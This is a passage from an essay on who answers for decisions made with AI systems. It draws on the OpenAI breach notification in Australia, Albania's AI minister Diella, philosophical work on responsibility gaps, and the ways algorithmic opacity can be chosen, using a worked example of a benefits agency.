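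When asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said people had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He conceded that this was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He promised that the company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. OpenAI had already shown some sign of change the week before, when it told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

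Kwon answered for conduct that, as far as anyone has reported, he did not choose. But the committee could still ask useful questions, because many of them concerned what people did after the breach, when someone at OpenAI decided when to tell the Australians and whom to email. Kwon's account may be mistaken, since he was partly describing his colleagues' motives. A forum with the power to demand documents could compare it with the company's messages from August. The federal government is still considering whether the breach violated Australian law. It is also considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

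### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella. It had begun as a chatbot that helped people use government services online, and its new task was to keep corruption out of public contracts. In a recorded speech shown in parliament, the government had Diella's avatar say that it had no ambitions or personal interests.

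The government presented Diella's lack of interests as a strength, because it meant Diella could not be bribed. But Diella also has nothing to lose, so it could not bear even symbolic responsibility. Opposition members asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports the question and quotes Rama's assurance that the government was not delegating final decisions to the system.

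A year later, Diella had apparently made few decisions. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been written. Nobody had named a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Prosecutors were investigating whether officials at the state agency that built and runs Diella had rigged contracts, and the agency's director was under house arrest. There was no sign that anyone had used Diella to commit the alleged crimes.

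Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the decrees that created the post. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request, mainly because it considered the provisions unsuitable for the kind of review they sought. The decrees remain in force, but the court stressed that AI cannot transfer or replace public powers or accountability (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026).

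The court published its full reasons in November. It described Diella, Albania's AI minister, as a platform without legal personality that nobody had appointed to the Council of Ministers, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026). Responsibility for anything done through an AI system stays with the official or public body that holds the legal power to do it. A company that loses a contract would still have to work out which official held the power, and the government could make that much easier by naming one.

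### The responsibility gap

The courts in these cases assumed that some person or organisation must be responsible, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine answers for what it does, because they can control it and predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act in ways that neither could have predicted or prevented. Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame them for those actions, and the machine cannot take the blame either, leaving a "responsibility gap". Society must then either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they do.

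In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze traces the responsibility gap to two conditions that many philosophers place on responsibility. You must have been in control of what you did and in a position to know what you were doing. The control condition may fail when a system decides without human approval, and the knowledge condition may fail when nobody can predict what the system will do. When a large team is involved, it is also hard to tell which members are responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands.

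*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) turns a similar idea into a formal argument. It sets out four requirements: people should answer only for outcomes they helped cause, they should answer only as far as they could foresee those outcomes, each person's share should be more than trivial, and no responsibility should be left unassigned. The paper argues that these requirements can conflict when people and AI agents act together.

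Suppose that full responsibility for a wrongful refusal counts as 1, and that what each party could foresee limits its share to 0.3 for the contractor, 0.2 for the agency's manager and 0.1 for the officer. The shares add up to at most 0.6, so at least 0.4 can't be assigned to anyone. We then have to either hold someone responsible for more than they could foresee or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

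*The Accountability Horizon* argues that accountability is legitimate only if, at a minimum, people answer just for what they could have foreseen. Ministerial responsibility violates this condition, since Parliament expects a minister to answer for blunders she could not have foreseen. Matthias could reply that a minister at least commands people whose work she could have checked. The distinction is fair, but an agency can usually test a model before relying on it, or decide not to use it.

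Another answer is that people can foresee a type of harm without foreseeing each instance. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that a model's unexpected behaviour still results from human intentions interacting with the way people trained it. Designers who build in randomness remain responsible for choosing a system with that range of possible outputs, in proportion to what they knew or should have known about the worst of them. The contractor could have predicted that a model trained on unfair decisions would refuse some people unfairly, even though it could not have predicted that the model would refuse this particular warehouse worker.

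This deals with many supposed gaps, but perhaps not all of them, because tracing a harm to someone's choice is not enough to show that the person deserves blame. If the model refuses people because their doctors use an old letter template, we can trace the fault to the training data without showing that anyone should have expected it.

#### Denying the gap

Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap altogether in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that we hold people responsible in several ways. We may see an action as reflecting someone's character, ask her to justify it, or impose a sanction, and one of these can be appropriate when another is not. Even if nobody is to blame for the refusal, we can ask the head of the agency to justify using the model. Tigard thinks these practices can extend to machines, which we might correct or sanction when they cause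 harm.

The part about people seems right, and it makes the gap much smaller than Matthias suggests. His argument concerns whether anyone deserves blame, but someone may have to answer even when nobody is to blame. Extending the practices to machines is less convincing. An engineer who corrects a model is managing it, in Strawson's sense, and that does nothing for a claimant who wants someone to justify the refusal of her claim.

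Goetze likewise asks what people should do after the harm, and compares the makers of a system with parents. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, we may not blame the parents, but we expect them to apologise, explain and help pay for the window. Goetze calls this relationship "moral entanglement" and thinks developers and the organisations using a system have a similar relationship with it. On this view, they should apologise for the system's mistakes and fix them, and replace the system if they cannot explain its decisions.

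The comparison doesn't support that last demand, since parents often can't explain their children's behavior either. The demand would also rule out opaque medical tools that have worked well in trials. An agency could take responsibility for an unexplained mistake by reversing the decision and compensating the claimant, without claiming to know what happened inside the model.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend what they call strict moral answerability. Someone who sets an AI agent to work owes an explanation for what it does, even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions beforehand. In their example, the head of a research group lets an agent handle her correspondence. She cannot check every message without losing the benefit of having an agent, so she has to set rules in advance and review what it did afterwards.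 If the agent sends unpublished results to a journalist, she must tell her colleagues what rules she had set and why. They may conclude that she had done everything reasonable, in which case she has answered for the leak but does not deserve blame for it.

This helps to explain why symbolic responsibility can be legitimate. Dugdale and Muilenburg did not make most of the decisions that went wrong, but each ran an organisation and could influence how its staff worked. The same reasoning limits how much responsibility an institution may place on its junior staff. An officer who has no say in how the agency uses the model, and only seconds to check each letter, has little opportunity to take precautions.

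### Blame and compensation

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* (2026) separates two questions that people often treat as one when an AI system causes harm: who is to blame, and who has to compensate the victim. The paper argues that they require different information and that answering one does not settle the other. It then examines whether the opacity of models prevents us from answering either.

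Compensation often requires little understanding of the model. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) points to strict liability, which requires someone to pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody proves that they did anything wrong. Without such rules, according to the paper, people will treat the harm as an unfortunate accident, and the victims will bear the losses. If strict liability applied to the benefits agency, the warehouse worker would have to show that she was entitled to the benefit, that the agency refused her, and how much she lost, but why the model produced its result would be irrelevant.

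They could matter again if the agency and the contractor disputed how to split the bill. The contractor might say that its model worked properly and the agency had given it incomplete files. The two could argue about the model for years, but a sensible rule would make the agency pay the claimant first.

Blame requires more information, although much of it is about people. To blame the contractor for the influence of postcodes, a tribunal would need to know whether the contractor's engineers had noticed that influence or would have found it with ordinary tests. Some understanding of the model helps, because a fault that appears in a simple regional comparison is less excusable than one that only months of research could reveal. But the tribunal does not need to understand every step from the file to the refusal.

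Blame still matters after it is settled who pays. Suppose the model saves the agency £2 million a year in salaries, and compensation for its mistakes costs £300,000. If the agency only has to pay, it may treat wrongful refusals as a business expense and carry on. Only someone with the right to question the agency can find out whether it could have avoided those refusals cheaply.

### Opacity as a choice

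*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) concentrates on information that organisations could disclose about AI decisions but choose not to. People who say that nobody can explain an AI decision usually mean instead that the model is too complex. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts for others has separate interests and knows things they do not. A builder, for example, may know that he has used cheap materials. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations making important decisions about people act, to varying degrees, on behalf of the public. Secrecy can hide that these organisations are serving their own interests.

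A common excuse for secrecy is that people would "game" the system if they knew how it worked. Cofone and Strandburg think disclosure creates a serious risk of this only when four conditions hold. The system must rely on an imperfect substitute for what it is supposed to measure. People must be able to change the feature it uses as a substitute, and doing so must be worthwhile for them. The change must also make them look more deserving without making them so.

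Suppose the benefits agency discloses that the model gives weight to a specialist's report. A claimant who then gets an honest report has supplied better evidence, which is what the agency should want. But if the agency discloses that the model favours letters containing the words "severe and permanent", doctors can easily add the words, whatever the patient's condition. Although the agency has a reason to keep that detail from claimants (it could still tell an auditor), it has a better reason to fix the model.

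Trade secrecy is the other common excuse. Its main justification is that companies would invest less in new products if competitors could copy them. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this justification does not apply to a system that a public agency builds for itself with public money. It is also weak when an agency commissions a system, because the price can already cover development costs.

They propose starting with information that reveals neither trade secrets nor ways to cheat, such as how often the system makes each kind of mistake and which groups the mistakes affect. If the pattern were lopsided, the organisation would be presumed to owe further disclosure unless it could explain why. A lopsided pattern is only a reason to investigate. Suppose an audit of 1,000 benefit claims finds 60 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful approvals. The agency appears to be saving money at claimants'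 expense. But if 900 of the claimants were entitled to the benefit, the system wrongly refused 6.7 per cent of them and wrongly approved 10 per cent of the other 100. It was therefore more likely to approve a claimant who was not entitled than to refuse one who was.

According to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, as Cofone reports, patients won about nine in ten of their appeals against refusals involving nH Predict, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to fewer than 20 appeals and at most about 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be lower than nine in ten. To estimate it, an outsider would have needed to see a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Cofone argues that UnitedHealth had the information that would have alerted people to the problem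 years earlier, and that nobody had required the company to disclose it.

People can choose opacity about human decisions too. A manager can tell officers not to keep notes, or avoid asking why one office refuses twice as many claims as another. The equal-opacity argument does not excuse these choices, because it compares what people and machines *cannot* reveal. Nor does it excuse the head of the benefits agency if she buys a model under a contract that forbids anyone to inspect it. She did not refuse the warehouse worker's claim, but she is responsible, and not just symbolically, for agreeing to terms that would keep the worker from finding out why the model refused it.
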